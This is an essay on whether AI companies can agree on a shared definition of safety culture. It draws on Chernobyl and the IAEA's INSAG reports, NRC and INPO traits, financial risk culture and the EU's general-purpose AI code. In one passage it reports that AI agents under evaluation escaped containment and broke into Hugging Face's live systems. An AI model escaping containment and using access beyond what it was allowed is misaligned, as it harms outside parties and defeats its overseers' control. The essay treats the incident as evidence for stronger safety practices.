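# Can AI development organisations agree on one definition of safety culture?

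## What safety culture means and why AI companies are asked to have one

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as speed or profit. The term comes from the nuclear industry, and critics now use it to criticise the companies that train the most capable AI models. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued in an essay for The Atlantic that new rules and laws would not go deep enough and that "we need to talk about culture", according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2025) reported.

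### From Chernobyl to a definition

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, during a test of whether a turbine could power the plant briefly until its diesel generators took over. Four months later, Soviet scientists explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. They blamed the staff. In a summary obtained by the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Soviet commission wrote that the operators had wanted "to finish the experiment faster" and had shown a "loss of the sense of danger".

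The IAEA's head asked a panel of outside experts, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), to write up the meeting, which it did in a week. In the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which specialists call INSAG-1, the panel largely accepted the Soviet account but warned that its own conclusions were provisional. The report also introduced the term "safety culture" without defining it.

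People in the industry quickly took up the phrase but used it in different ways. When INSAG returned to the subject five years later, its members found "no consensus" on what it meant. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, therefore defined the term as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" whose purpose is to give nuclear safety issues, as an "overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance".

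INSAG's definition names both organisations and individuals, which divides the work between managers and employees. Managers must provide clear responsibilities, enough trained staff and regular review, and employees must respond with a questioning attitude and careful work. "Overriding priority" means that safety comes first when it conflicts with output or a deadline. "Warranted by their significance" means that the response should be proportionate to the issue, so a reactor should stop for a doubtful shutdown system but not for a dead light bulb in a corridor. Somebody still has to judge how significant an issue is. Nuclear staff can consult safety analyses, some of which include calculated probabilities, but an AI company that borrowed the wording would have to decide what to consult instead.

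INSAG also predicted that everyone in the industry would read its description and answer, "But this is what we do already". It therefore argued that attitudes, though they can't be seen directly, have visible effects, and it devoted the later part of INSAG-4 to those effects. It offered questions that organisations could use to examine themselves, such as whether staff follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method is available, whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens, and whether the plant rewards high output in a way that compromises safety. INSAG stated explicitly that the questions were not a checklist with yes or no answers.

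A year later the panel had to revise its account of Chernobyl, because two Soviet commissions had reported facts that the Soviet delegation had not disclosed in Vienna. The most damaging of these concerned the control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to stop the chain reaction. Most of Chernobyl's rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When such a rod dropped from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel, which briefly strengthened the chain reaction there. The emergency shutdown therefore probably helped to destroy the reactor. Engineers had discovered the flaw at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. Some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule. Participants in Vienna had heard, for example, that procedures forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts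 of heat, but no such prohibition had existed.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, shifted the emphasis from the operators to the reactor's design and the organisations around it. The panel still faulted the staff, who had altered the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, but it now traced the accident to deficient safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations".

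INSAG found poor safety culture when it thought the operators were chiefly at fault, and it kept the finding after its understanding of the facts had changed. A sceptic could argue that a term that fits any set of facts explains very little. But the panel based its 1992 case on facts that others could check. A known flaw had not been fixed, and the authorities had approved a reactor design that failed many of the country's own requirements. Anyone who accuses an AI company of poor safety culture needs facts of the same kind, or the company can simply deny the accusation.

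In 1993, Britain's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (ACSNI) produced the other definition that researchers use most often. It described safety culture as the product of individual and group "values, attitudes, perceptions, competencies, and patterns of behaviour". These determine how committed an organisation is to managing health and safety, and how well and in what style it does so. They are easier to study than INSAG's "characteristics". A researcher can ask people about their attitudes and perceptions in a questionnaire, test their competencies, and watch their behaviour or trace it in records, though none of these methods is perfect.

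ACSNI did not state in that sentence that safety must come first. INSAG's definition includes that priority, and it has also proved easy to adapt. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), an entry in a radiation protection glossary, shows that the IAEA's 2016 version replaced "nuclear plant safety" with "protection and safety" and changed little else. An AI version could in principle replace that phrase again, but AI companies would first have to agree on what to put in its place.

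### Climate, written procedures and standards

People often confuse safety culture with things that are easier to observe, such as safety climate, which is what staff say at one moment, usually in a survey, about how their workplace treats safety. If a hygiene inspector has just visited a restaurant, nearly all the cooks will say that hygiene comes first. Those answers reflect the restaurant's safety climate, while its culture shows in what the cooks do with doubtful chicken when the fridge fails on a busy Saturday night. Climate surveys are worth using because they are cheap and can be repeated every year, but their results may shift after an incident or a speech by the chief executive even if staff habits have not changed.

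A safety management system, as distinct from a safety culture, consists of the written procedures, reporting lines and approvals through which an organisation controls its risks. For example, a rule that fire doors stay shut is part of an office's management system, but in many offices with that rule somebody props the door open with a chair every summer, and that habit is part of the culture. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General of the IAEA, wrote in his foreword to the 2002 report INSAG-15 that formal systems are essential and that winning the workforce's commitment to safety is equally important.

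Chernobyl is a clearer example than the office door, because people there could follow the rules and still show a poor safety culture. The operators had switched off the emergency cooling system for the test. INSAG first listed this among the failings, then learned that the test schedule required it and that the chief engineer had given special approval. The system stayed off for a long time while the reactor ran at half power, which seems to have troubled nobody. The panel concluded that switching it off had not affected the accident, but still held, in the 1992 IAEA report, that leaving it off for so long under those conditions showed a poor level of safety culture.

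This distinction is the important one for AI companies because written procedures are what they can most easily show to outsiders. People Matters reported that Robinson had helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's written rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. His complaint was about the company's pace and habits. A good framework would not refute that complaint, though one can still disagree with him about OpenAI.

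"Safety culture" can mean how an organisation treats safety, whether well or badly, or it can mean a standard that the organisation should meet. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, understood it as "the way we typically do things around here". In that sense, every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad. ACSNI's definition works in the same way. Under it, a company with careless attitudes and sloppy habits has a safety culture, but a poor one. INSAG, by contrast, meant a standard. In 1992, its members explained that they had coined the term for the safety regime that "should prevail" at a nuclear plant.

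When critics write that an AI company *lacks* a safety culture, they can only be using the term in INSAG's sense, as a standard to be met. The choice of definition also affects what companies would be agreeing to. A purely descriptive definition is easy to accept because it does not require anyone to change, and it is useful to researchers because they can apply it to good and bad organisations alike. A definition that sets a standard separates companies that meet it from those that do not, so each will bargain over the wording with its own position in mind. ACSNI found a workable compromise by adding to its neutral definition a description of a *positive* safety culture, in which people communicate on the basis of mutual trust, agree that safety is important and have confidence in the preventive measures. AI companies could do the same, provided that they agreed to both parts at once.

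### What a shared definition would be for

A common definition of safety culture is needed when outsiders, including other companies, have to make sense of what a company does, though a company can run a careful laboratory without one. If one developer counts a staff survey as evidence of its safety culture and another counts the number of launches it has delayed, a journalist, an insurer or a prospective employee who compares them learns almost nothing. INSAG recommended in the IAEA report of 1991 that managers bring in outside experts, partly because they know what has worked elsewhere and give staff something to emulate. Companies lose some of that benefit when they and the experts mean different things by safety culture, because the exchange becomes difficult.

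Auditors have a similar but more serious problem. The IAEA conceded in its guidance for assessing safety culture that even comprehensive checks of equipment, documents and procedures "would not necessarily reveal the strength of safety culture", because so much of it is not directly visible. An auditor therefore has to interview people, watch them work and draw conclusions. If the company has not accepted a definition beforehand, management can dismiss any unwelcome conclusion as the auditor's private opinion. An agreed definition gives both sides a shared basis for discussing the conclusions, although the audit still requires judgement.

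The nuclear evidence suggests that the strongest reason for a shared definition is to help companies learn from small accidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. In 1975 a Chernobyl-type reactor at the Leningrad plant had an accident that some specialists later regarded as a forerunner of the Chernobyl disaster. The IAEA panel found that Chernobyl's operating staff did not know what had happened at Leningrad or why, because the organisations that ran the plants did not share such information. AI companies are in a similar position if each discovers on its own how its models get past a given safeguard. A shared definition could make reporting part of safety culture and settle which events count, so that one company can understand another's reports. It could also include what safety specialists call a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes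 without punishment but recklessness still has consequences. In 1991 INSAG described this balance, advising managers to discipline gross negligence but never in a way that encourages staff to conceal errors.

But sharing information is not enough. Engineers at Ignalina found the flaw in the control rods three years before the Chernobyl explosion, and nobody followed up on whatever word of it reached other plants. A definition of safety culture that covered reporting but not acting on reports would have missed this failure.

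Finally, a shared definition would let others hold a company to its word. According to People Matters, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to Robinson's essay by saying that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson and the spokesperson may both be right. Such pauses could be signs of an organisation that puts safety first or repairs after something has already gone wrong, and outsiders have no agreed test for telling which. INSAG foresaw this reaction in 1991, and a company can keep giving it as long as it alone decides what counts as safety culture.

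If one authority had legal power over all AI companies, it could write the definition of safety culture itself, and the companies would not need to agree on one. But AI companies work under different governments, and the laws and accords now in force cover only some of them. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that six companies promised to "self-police" in one American accord. The nuclear industry has no world regulator either. INSAG could only advise, and the operators' own associations did part of the work. But INSAG assumed that a national authority with real powers would regulate every plant. It treated legislation as the basis of safety culture, and it counted the weakness of the Soviet regulator among the factors that contributed to Chernobyl. Without such an authority behind them, AI companies that want a common definition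 must agree on the wording with their competitors, decide whom to admit as inspectors, and find some way to deter companies from signing the text and ignoring it. Any company can also decline to take part, and those with the weakest practices have the most reason to do so.

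## Settling what the definition is about

People drafting a shared definition of safety culture may disagree about its subject before they reach its wording. One may want to prevent a catastrophe, while another wants to stop software from treating patients and job applicants unfairly. That disagreement is easier to discuss before anyone has a text to defend. The drafters also need to decide whether the definition describes values or practices, whom it covers, and how far they must agree on their reasons for signing it.

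### Which harms count

INSAG's members could assume that the accident to prevent was a release of radiation. AI policy researcher David Manheim argued in a 2023 preprint that a safety culture usually requires this kind of agreement about the risks, and that the AI field lacks it.

Most of his other obstacles concern how habits form. People pay attention to a hazard when they work beside it or suffer when something fails, as pilots do. Most of the AI risks that worried Manheim are rare, lie in the future or fall on people other than those responsible. Other industries maintain safety habits through checklists and exercises, but these deal with hazards that exist now, and he thought they did not suit most AI risks. AI staff also bring norms from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their own work, and from start-ups, which prize speed. Such norms are hard to change once established.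 Manheim still thought companies could build new routines around looking for future risks, for example through audits and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report of the incident as proof that the concern is no longer hypothetical. Companies can now base an exercise on a real incident. But the harm fell on outsiders, as one would expect from Manheim's argument, and advocates of safety culture at AI companies still disagree about what it should prevent.

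Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wanted AI developers to have a safety culture because they feared catastrophe, including human extinction. In their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, they described how OpenAI researchers accidentally flipped the sign of a reward while cleaning up code. A model that was supposed to learn to give helpful answers instead learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. They worried about what an equally ordinary mistake could do in a much more capable system.

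Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also recommend a safety culture, but they reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself. They argue that AI safety should concern harms people are suffering now, especially people who are already marginalised. One of their examples is software that selected high-risk patients in the United States for extra care. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but they used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues think that talk of existential risk draws attention away from cases like this one, in which people, software and incentives combine to cause harm.

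Published research gives the drafters limited help in choosing between these views. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* summarises a review of peer-reviewed AI safety papers up to November 2023, which found that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. This counts against equating AI safety with preventing extinction, but it doesn't show what the people who run AI companies, who would have to sign the definition, fear.

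The drafters may also misjudge their own use of the word "safety". *What Is AI Safety?*, a 2025 paper, uses the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the concept people think they are applying and the one that actually guides them in particular cases. A drafter may sincerely say that safety means preventing harm from AI, then leave a study of biased hiring software off every list of safety work. It would therefore help to have the group classify a dozen concrete cases before asking anyone for a general definition.

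The drafters could try to avoid the dispute by naming no harms. The best argument for this comes from Barkett and colleagues, who compared the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. In each case they found what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a breach of safety norms as normal because nothing terrible has followed. A shuttle, a reactor and an airliner endanger people in different ways, so a definition aimed at the normalisation of deviance would not have to choose among harms. However, because Barkett and colleagues picked famous, well-documented disasters, their cases help to explain how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster.

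The history of car safety suggests that if a definition names no harms, companies may leave out the ones they control. Kroll and colleagues recount that American carmakers once promoted safety as engineering, education and enforcement, with engineering meaning the design of roads. Safety thus covered only things carmakers did not control. In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader attacked this view in a book that drew attention to pedestrians and to the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of their own car. An AI company that could choose which harms count might likewise decide that safety means stopping customers from misusing its models, and leave out everything that happens during its own tests.

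Safety engineers begin by listing the losses they want to prevent. Dobbe (2022) explains in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that they define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough, so they need the list to know which hazards to look for. The drafters could therefore require each company to publish its own list of losses, and add a short list that binds them all. The Hugging Face attack belongs on the shared list because people who fear losing control of AI can see it as an early example, and people who care about present harms can see it as a case where a company's testing harmed a bystander.

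Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest sorting such lists by whether the victims are individuals, particular groups or society as a whole. They would then rank harms by their severity and by how many people a system reaches. Ranking would restart the disagreement, because the drafters would have to weigh a small and disputed chance of extinction against the near certainty of misjudging thousands of patients. I doubt that any wording can settle that, but a shared definition does not need a ranking if it specifies which losses count.

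A definition of safety culture needs to settle what companies promise about losses. Kroll and colleagues distinguish safety, which aims to eliminate defined losses, from risk management, which trades them off against other goals and keeps them below a tolerable level. A company that promises risk management has made a much weaker commitment, even if it calls both safety.

### Values or practices

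INSAG defined safety culture in terms of characteristics and attitudes, and ACSNI added competencies and patterns of behaviour. Safety scientists have never agreed which of these make up the culture. Guldenmund (2000) reviewed the research in *The nature of safety culture* and reported that two decades of work had produced no consensus on the cause, content or consequences of safety culture and climate. In *Navigating The Safety Culture Construct*, Cooper (2016) still found a confusing number of definitions and called the need for consensus urgent.

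Much of the dispute is about whether culture is something an organisation has or something it is. Managers tend to favour the first view, under which they can build a culture for a purpose. Cooper (2000) defended a version of this view in *Towards a model of safety culture*. He argued that, in practice, people create a safety culture by deliberately changing features of the organisation, and that managers should divide the job into smaller goals, such as carrying out risk assessments or getting senior managers to act on what they say. He defined the result as the observable effort that all members make to improve safety every day. He warned that a programme would fail if it tried to change attitudes while ignoring people's behaviour and the conditions they worked in.

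Many social scientists take the other view, that culture grows out of a group's life together and nobody designs it. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, uses the psychologist Edgar Schein's model, in which culture has layers. The outer layer consists of things a visitor can see or record, such as documents, behaviour and professed values. The core consists of basic assumptions so familiar that the group's members cannot report them. An AI company might profess caution in every policy while its staff assume, without saying so, that they can fix any problem after launch. If Guldenmund is right, signing a statement of values commits only the outer layer of a company's culture.

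Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, adds the political objection that people who treat culture as a tool usually end up measuring the attitudes of individual workers, often those with the least authority. Her main case is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. BP had taken comfort from falling personal injury rates, which were a poor measure of whether the plant itself was safe. After the explosion, it named worker fatigue as one of the root causes, but an independent panel traced the fatigue to management, which had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more staff. If safety culture is defined as a set of values, an AI company could easily repeat this mistake by blaming a tired engineer for approving a test at two in the morning when a manager had set the deadline.

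Kroll and colleagues take up Silbey's warning that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their account, culture gives people permission to act, for example by allowing a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the act succeeds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. They cite experiments in which researchers appointed one member of a team to argue against the others. The appointed critic had little effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality, so a company can adopt a good practice without benefiting from it.

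This is a strong argument against equating a safety culture with a list of practices, but a definition doesn't have to do that. It can state what the culture is meant to achieve, name practices that every signatory must follow, and acknowledge that a company could follow them all and still have a poor culture. Kroll and colleagues do much the same when they follow their warning with several recommended practices.

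Kroll and colleagues' most useful example comes from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large websites running agree with management on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate over a period. If a service must work 99.9 per cent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that allowance, the engineers can delay new features until the service is stable. Executives can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders commit themselves in advance. People can find out whether the company delayed the feature without having to judge its executives' motives.

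Practices are the better starting point for rivals who need to agree, because one company can observe whether another follows them. These should include practices not labelled "safety". Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) warn that researchers who study only the safety-related part of a culture risk losing the rigour that the idea of culture offers. In an AI company, how managers set launch dates and award promotions may matter as much as anything the safety team does.

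### Who is covered

Safety staff would be the easiest group to cover, because they already know the vocabulary and would probably agree quickly, but they seldom decide what a company releases. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety teams, product teams and leaders in AI companies work with different information and incentives, so a warning may never reach the people who could act on it. A definition limited to safety staff would not close that gap.

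A definition that covers the whole company faces a different difficulty, because a company rarely has one culture. Cooper describes an organisation where one department assesses the risks before every job while another evades the rules to keep production going, and an average of the two would describe neither department. The drafters could require the same practices of every department, including the board, without expecting everyone to think alike. Silbey suggests that competing groups within an organisation can make it safer, and a safety team would add little if it always agreed with the product team.

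Contractors are harder to include because a company does not manage them directly, but the *Challenger* disaster is a good reason to try. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a contractor, argued against it and told NASA that the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. NASA went ahead, and all seven astronauts died. AI companies also use contractors, for instance to label data and test models, and these people may notice a problem first. A definition could require companies to give contractors the same right to raise concerns as employees, and to put it in their contracts.

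Outside testers need different treatment because their job is to judge the company, so they should not become too much a part of it. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety work on the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator, and Barkett and colleagues argue that trust between Boeing and the regulator had replaced independent checking. They want AI evaluators who do not depend on developers for access or money and who can publish what they find. The definition should therefore cover how a company treats its testers, including whether it lets them report bad news, but leave the testers to set their own standards.

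Small developers could reasonably object to a definition written for companies with thousands of employees. A laboratory of twelve people cannot set up an independent safety department, though it can ask someone outside a project to answer a concern about that project. INSAG's phrase about the attention "warranted by their significance" helps to meet this objection if the drafters tie significance to what a model can do and not to its developer's size, since a small team can release a dangerous model.

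A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it after discovering a fault, but developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies. Practices that rely on stopping a model after release are therefore of little use to open-weight developers, who would need stricter checks beforehand. If the drafters ignore this, they will write a definition that open-weight developers can't follow, and some of those developers will see it as an attempt to shut them out.

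Past accidents give little reason to exempt public laboratories on the ground that they do not seek profit. NASA, a public agency, launched *Challenger*, and the Soviet state owned the Chernobyl plant. Public bodies also have schedules and reputations to protect, and their researchers bring the academic norms that worried Manheim.

### Whether signatories need the same reasons

Drafters who settle all this will still disagree about why safety matters most. Three theories from outside safety science help explain how much that disagreement should worry them.

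The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". People use these words to praise an achievement with several parts, which they rank differently, so they can argue for ever without anyone being confused or dishonest. Guldenmund applied the label to safety culture in his 2010 book. If the label fits, the drafters should not wait for one side to win. But Gallie also thought that the people in such a dispute all accept the authority of an earlier example. AI companies have no such example among themselves, since none would accept a competitor as the model of a good safety culture. They would have to borrow one from aviation or nuclear power.

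In a 1989 study, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer, two scholars of science, examined how people with different aims worked together in the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. The director wanted evidence for his theories about evolution and the environment, amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They could cooperate because the director had collectors record the same details about each specimen on standard forms. Star and Griesemer called the specimens and forms "boundary objects", which mean different things to different groups but have enough shared structure for all of them to use. A standard form for reporting near misses could serve AI companies in the same way.

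The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements" in 1995. People may agree to protect an endangered species, for example, even if one values nature for its own sake and another hopes the species will yield a medicine. They make more progress by leaving their deeper reasons out of the discussion. Sunstein also noted the reverse, where people endorse a general principle, such as equality, but disagree about what it requires.

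Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are considering a rule about training runs, the weeks or months of computing in which a model learns from data. Alder fears that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Birch thinks this is far-fetched and worries about models that leak private records or treat people differently by race. Under the rule, if any employee calls for a halt, the run must stop that day and cannot resume until someone outside the product team has answered the concern in writing. Engineers save copies of a model as it trains, so a halt delays the run and costs money but does not destroy the work.

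Alder accepts the rule because a dangerous ability might appear halfway through training. Birch accepts it because bad data causes damage during training and is harder to deal with afterwards. Neither has to persuade the other, and both now have a rule that an outsider can check.

During a training run, an Alder employee reports that the model gives alarmingly good advice on growing a virus. Alder pauses the run for two weeks. When the same thing happens at Birch, a manager replies that the advice is in textbooks and that filters will block it at release, and the run resumes that evening. Later, employees at both companies find medical records in the training data. Birch pauses for two weeks, while Alder makes a note to clean the data later and resumes after an hour. Both companies have obeyed the rule, and each can report two halts. Anyone who compared these counts would conclude that the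 companies were equally careful, although each dismissed a danger that the other took seriously.

Alder and Birch had agreed on a principle, "answer the concern", but had never discussed how to apply it. This is Sunstein's second kind of agreement. They thought they had the first kind, in which people agree on a particular rule without sharing a theory.

The companies could solve part of this by agreeing on who has to prove what. According to Barkett and colleagues, pressure to launch before *Challenger* had reversed the burden of proof at NASA, so that people who urged caution had to show that a flight was unsafe. The rule could put the burden on whoever wants to resume training. That would help an employee who has a worrying result but no proof. The manager at Birch would still ask what the run had to be safe against, though, and the companies would have to return to their lists of harms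 to answer.

A better repair is to name in advance some of the reasons for stopping. Kroll and colleagues observe that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has already agreed to treat that concern as decisive. Alder and Birch could therefore make a trade in which Birch stops for signs of help with biological weapons and Alder stops for private medical records. Each would accept some halts it considered pointless in return for the other's signature. They would still have to write down which test results count as a sign, which is tedious but much easier than changing each other's minds.

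The trade creates a problem inside each company, because staff have to carry out a rule whose purpose they may not believe in. *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard*, an essay on safety practices in AI development, warns that people learn to tune out a safety protocol that seems wrong to them. This is one writer's judgement, though it fits how people often treat compulsory training courses. Rival companies can sign the same rule for different reasons, but the people within each company need at least one reason that they accept. Birch's managers might tell their staff that Birch halts for Alder's fear in return for Alder protecting private data. If the staff don't accept that either, the essay's argument suggests that the rule would work only if an outside regulator imposed it, and AI companies have no common regulator.

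## Choosing the elements and drafting the text

Companies that agree on which losses count still have to write their definition down. Most existing texts consist of a sentence that defines safety culture and a list of elements, such as leadership commitment or freedom to raise concerns. Almost anyone can agree to the sentence, but the elements are harder to agree on because they describe what managers and staff have to do.

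### Lists from nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors and also oversees hospitals that treat patients with radioactive materials and firms that use radiation to inspect industrial equipment. It wanted one text for all of them. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defined nuclear safety culture as the "core values and behaviors" that result from "a collective commitment by leaders and individuals to emphasize safety over competing goals" in order to protect people and the environment.

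The commission added nine elements, which it called traits. Under "leadership safety values and actions", leaders show their commitment to safety in what they decide and do. "Personal accountability" means that everyone takes responsibility for safety. People with a "questioning attitude" avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions in search of errors. "Problem identification and resolution" covers finding safety issues promptly, evaluating them fully and correcting them in proportion to their significance. "Work processes" requires managers to plan and control work so that it stays safe, and "continuous learning" requires the organisation to look for ways to improve safety and use them. The other three traits concern how people deal with one another. "Effective safety communication" keeps attention on safety, a "respectful work environment" rests on trust, and an "environment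 for raising concerns" lets people speak up without fear of retaliation, intimidation, harassment or discrimination.

The wording on raising concerns in the NRC's 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* is unusually specific because the commission had already dealt with retaliation against workers who complained. According to the statement's web page, workers at the Millstone nuclear plant suffered retaliation for whistleblowing, and the commission responded in 1996 with a separate policy on the subject. AI companies will probably also write their best clauses about things that have already gone wrong for them.

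American reactor operators have their own standards body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) uses the NRC's definition and nearly the same traits, but lists ten because it treats decision-making as a separate trait. It also breaks each trait into more detailed expectations. Staff should stop when they meet uncertain conditions and evaluate the risk before going on. Operators have the authority to put the plant into a safe state when something unexpected happens. Anyone who proposes an action must show that it is safe, whereas before the *Challenger* launch NASA expected those who objected to prove that launching was unsafe.

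INPO's list also covers things a safety team can't fix by itself. Leaders have to provide enough people and equipment and make sure rewards and sanctions support safe choices. Each plant needs a way of raising concerns that is independent of line managers, a low threshold for recording problems, and a system for learning from its own and other plants' experience. Such a system would have helped the Chernobyl staff who had never heard what went wrong at Leningrad.

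The NRC's *Draft Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2009) used firmer wording than the final version. It kept INSAG's phrase "overriding priority" and applied it to both safety and security. Its list of characteristics included sufficient resources, decision-making that protects safety, and clearly defined roles. Two years later, after workshops with the organisations it regulates, the commission had replaced "overriding priority" with "emphasize". None of the nine traits in the final version named resources, decision-making or roles, and the word "security" had been removed from both the definition and the traits.

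The change of verb matters because a manager who listens carefully to a safety objection and then overrules it to meet a deadline has arguably emphasised safety, but has not given it overriding priority. But the commission had practical reasons for the shorter text. Some commenters on the draft warned that the word "security" would confuse licensees, especially those who handle radioactive materials outside power plants. The commission also wanted a brief statement that could apply to a small clinic as well as a reactor.

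INPO adopted the common sentence, with its softer wording, and added that in commercial nuclear power safety "remains the overriding priority". It covered resources, roles and decision-making in its detailed expectations. AI companies could similarly all sign a general definition, and those with the most capable models could also sign stricter additions to it. A twelve-person laboratory that trains a small model would then have no reason to delay the rules for a company that trains a very dangerous one.

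AI companies should be more careful about copying the NRC's text on its own. The commission said it would not monitor values, had not developed the traits for inspections, and could not enforce a policy statement. Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Dave Lochbaum (2014) complained in *NRC and Safety Culture* that the NRC had said how "swell" positive safety cultures were without requiring any plant owner to have one. Plant owners also had to obey the NRC's binding regulations, though, so the NRC did not have to rely on the policy statement alone. AI companies would often have only their voluntary text to rely on.

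### Reason's four cultures and the financial version

The psychologist James Reason gave a shorter list in his 1997 book on organisational accidents, with four elements that depend on one another. In a reporting culture, people tell the organisation about their own errors and near misses, which they will do only if it also has a just culture. In a flexible culture, control passes in an emergency from the senior person to whoever knows most about the problem, and returns when the emergency ends. In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from its reports and makes the necessary reforms.

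Reason's list is useful to drafters because it explains why the elements belong together. If a company sets up a reporting form but punishes the first person to use it, people will soon stop reporting. If reports do arrive but the company is unwilling to change, known problems will go unfixed, as happened after Soviet engineers found the control-rod flaw at Ignalina. But the four cultures give drafters little guidance on money or deadlines, which is where critics of AI companies think the trouble starts.

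Risk culture is the financial term for much the same thing as safety culture, applied to risk-taking in general. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, regards weak risk culture as a root cause of the global financial crisis. According to its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2014), a sound risk culture supports appropriate awareness, behaviour and judgement about taking risks, and ensures that staff promptly recognise, escalate and address risks beyond the institution's appetite.

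Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) lists the four indicators the board gave supervisors: tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. In a bank, this would mean that directors follow the values they promote, traders answer for the risks they take, junior staff can question a deal, and bonuses don't reward people for taking risks that endanger the bank.

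The board deliberately did not define a "target" culture. Each institution defines its own risk culture and documents what supports it, and a supervisor then judges whether the result is sound. The supervisor also considers how willing the institution is to document its culture. This approach works only if somebody has the power to tell an institution that its definition is too weak. It might appeal to AI companies because they would not have to agree on a definition, but without a common regulator they would mostly be assessing themselves.

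### What official AI documents contain

The most detailed official text on culture in AI companies is Measure 8.3 of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Companies can use the code, which is voluntary, to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.3 applies to models that carry "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. Signatories undertake to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The measure gives seven examples of indicators:

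1. Leaders set the tone from the top, for instance by clearly communicating the company's safety framework to staff.
2. The company allows clear communication about decisions on systemic risk, and allows people to challenge those decisions.
3. Staff who assess and reduce systemic risk have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's framework.
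5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately.
6. The company informs workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance on its website.
7. The company does not retaliate in any form against a person "publishing or providing" work-related information about systemic risks to competent authorities, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it.

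These are examples, not a definition. The code's glossary defines "near miss" and even "appropriate", but has no entry for risk culture. In Measure 8.3, the drafters also chose "examples" over "including", which the glossary says introduces a set of items that companies must treat as the minimum. They joined the last two items with "and/or". A company could therefore adopt only some of the seven and argue that it had promoted a healthy risk culture by other means.

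The list also mixes elements with evidence for them. Leaders can set the tone from the top, but a favourable survey result is only a sign that they may have done so, and a company can't decide to get one. In the item on retaliation, it is unclear whether "publishing" protects someone who speaks to a newspaper or only someone who goes to the authorities. The item also doesn't clearly cover an engineer who complains to her own manager, though the NRC's trait on raising concerns would.

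Measure 8.3 also covers fewer people than the nuclear lists do. INPO applies safety culture to every employee, from the board of directors down. Measure 8.3 promotes a healthy culture in general, but the approach it describes is for people with formal responsibility for systemic risk. That approach may not cover a product manager who sets an impossible launch date.

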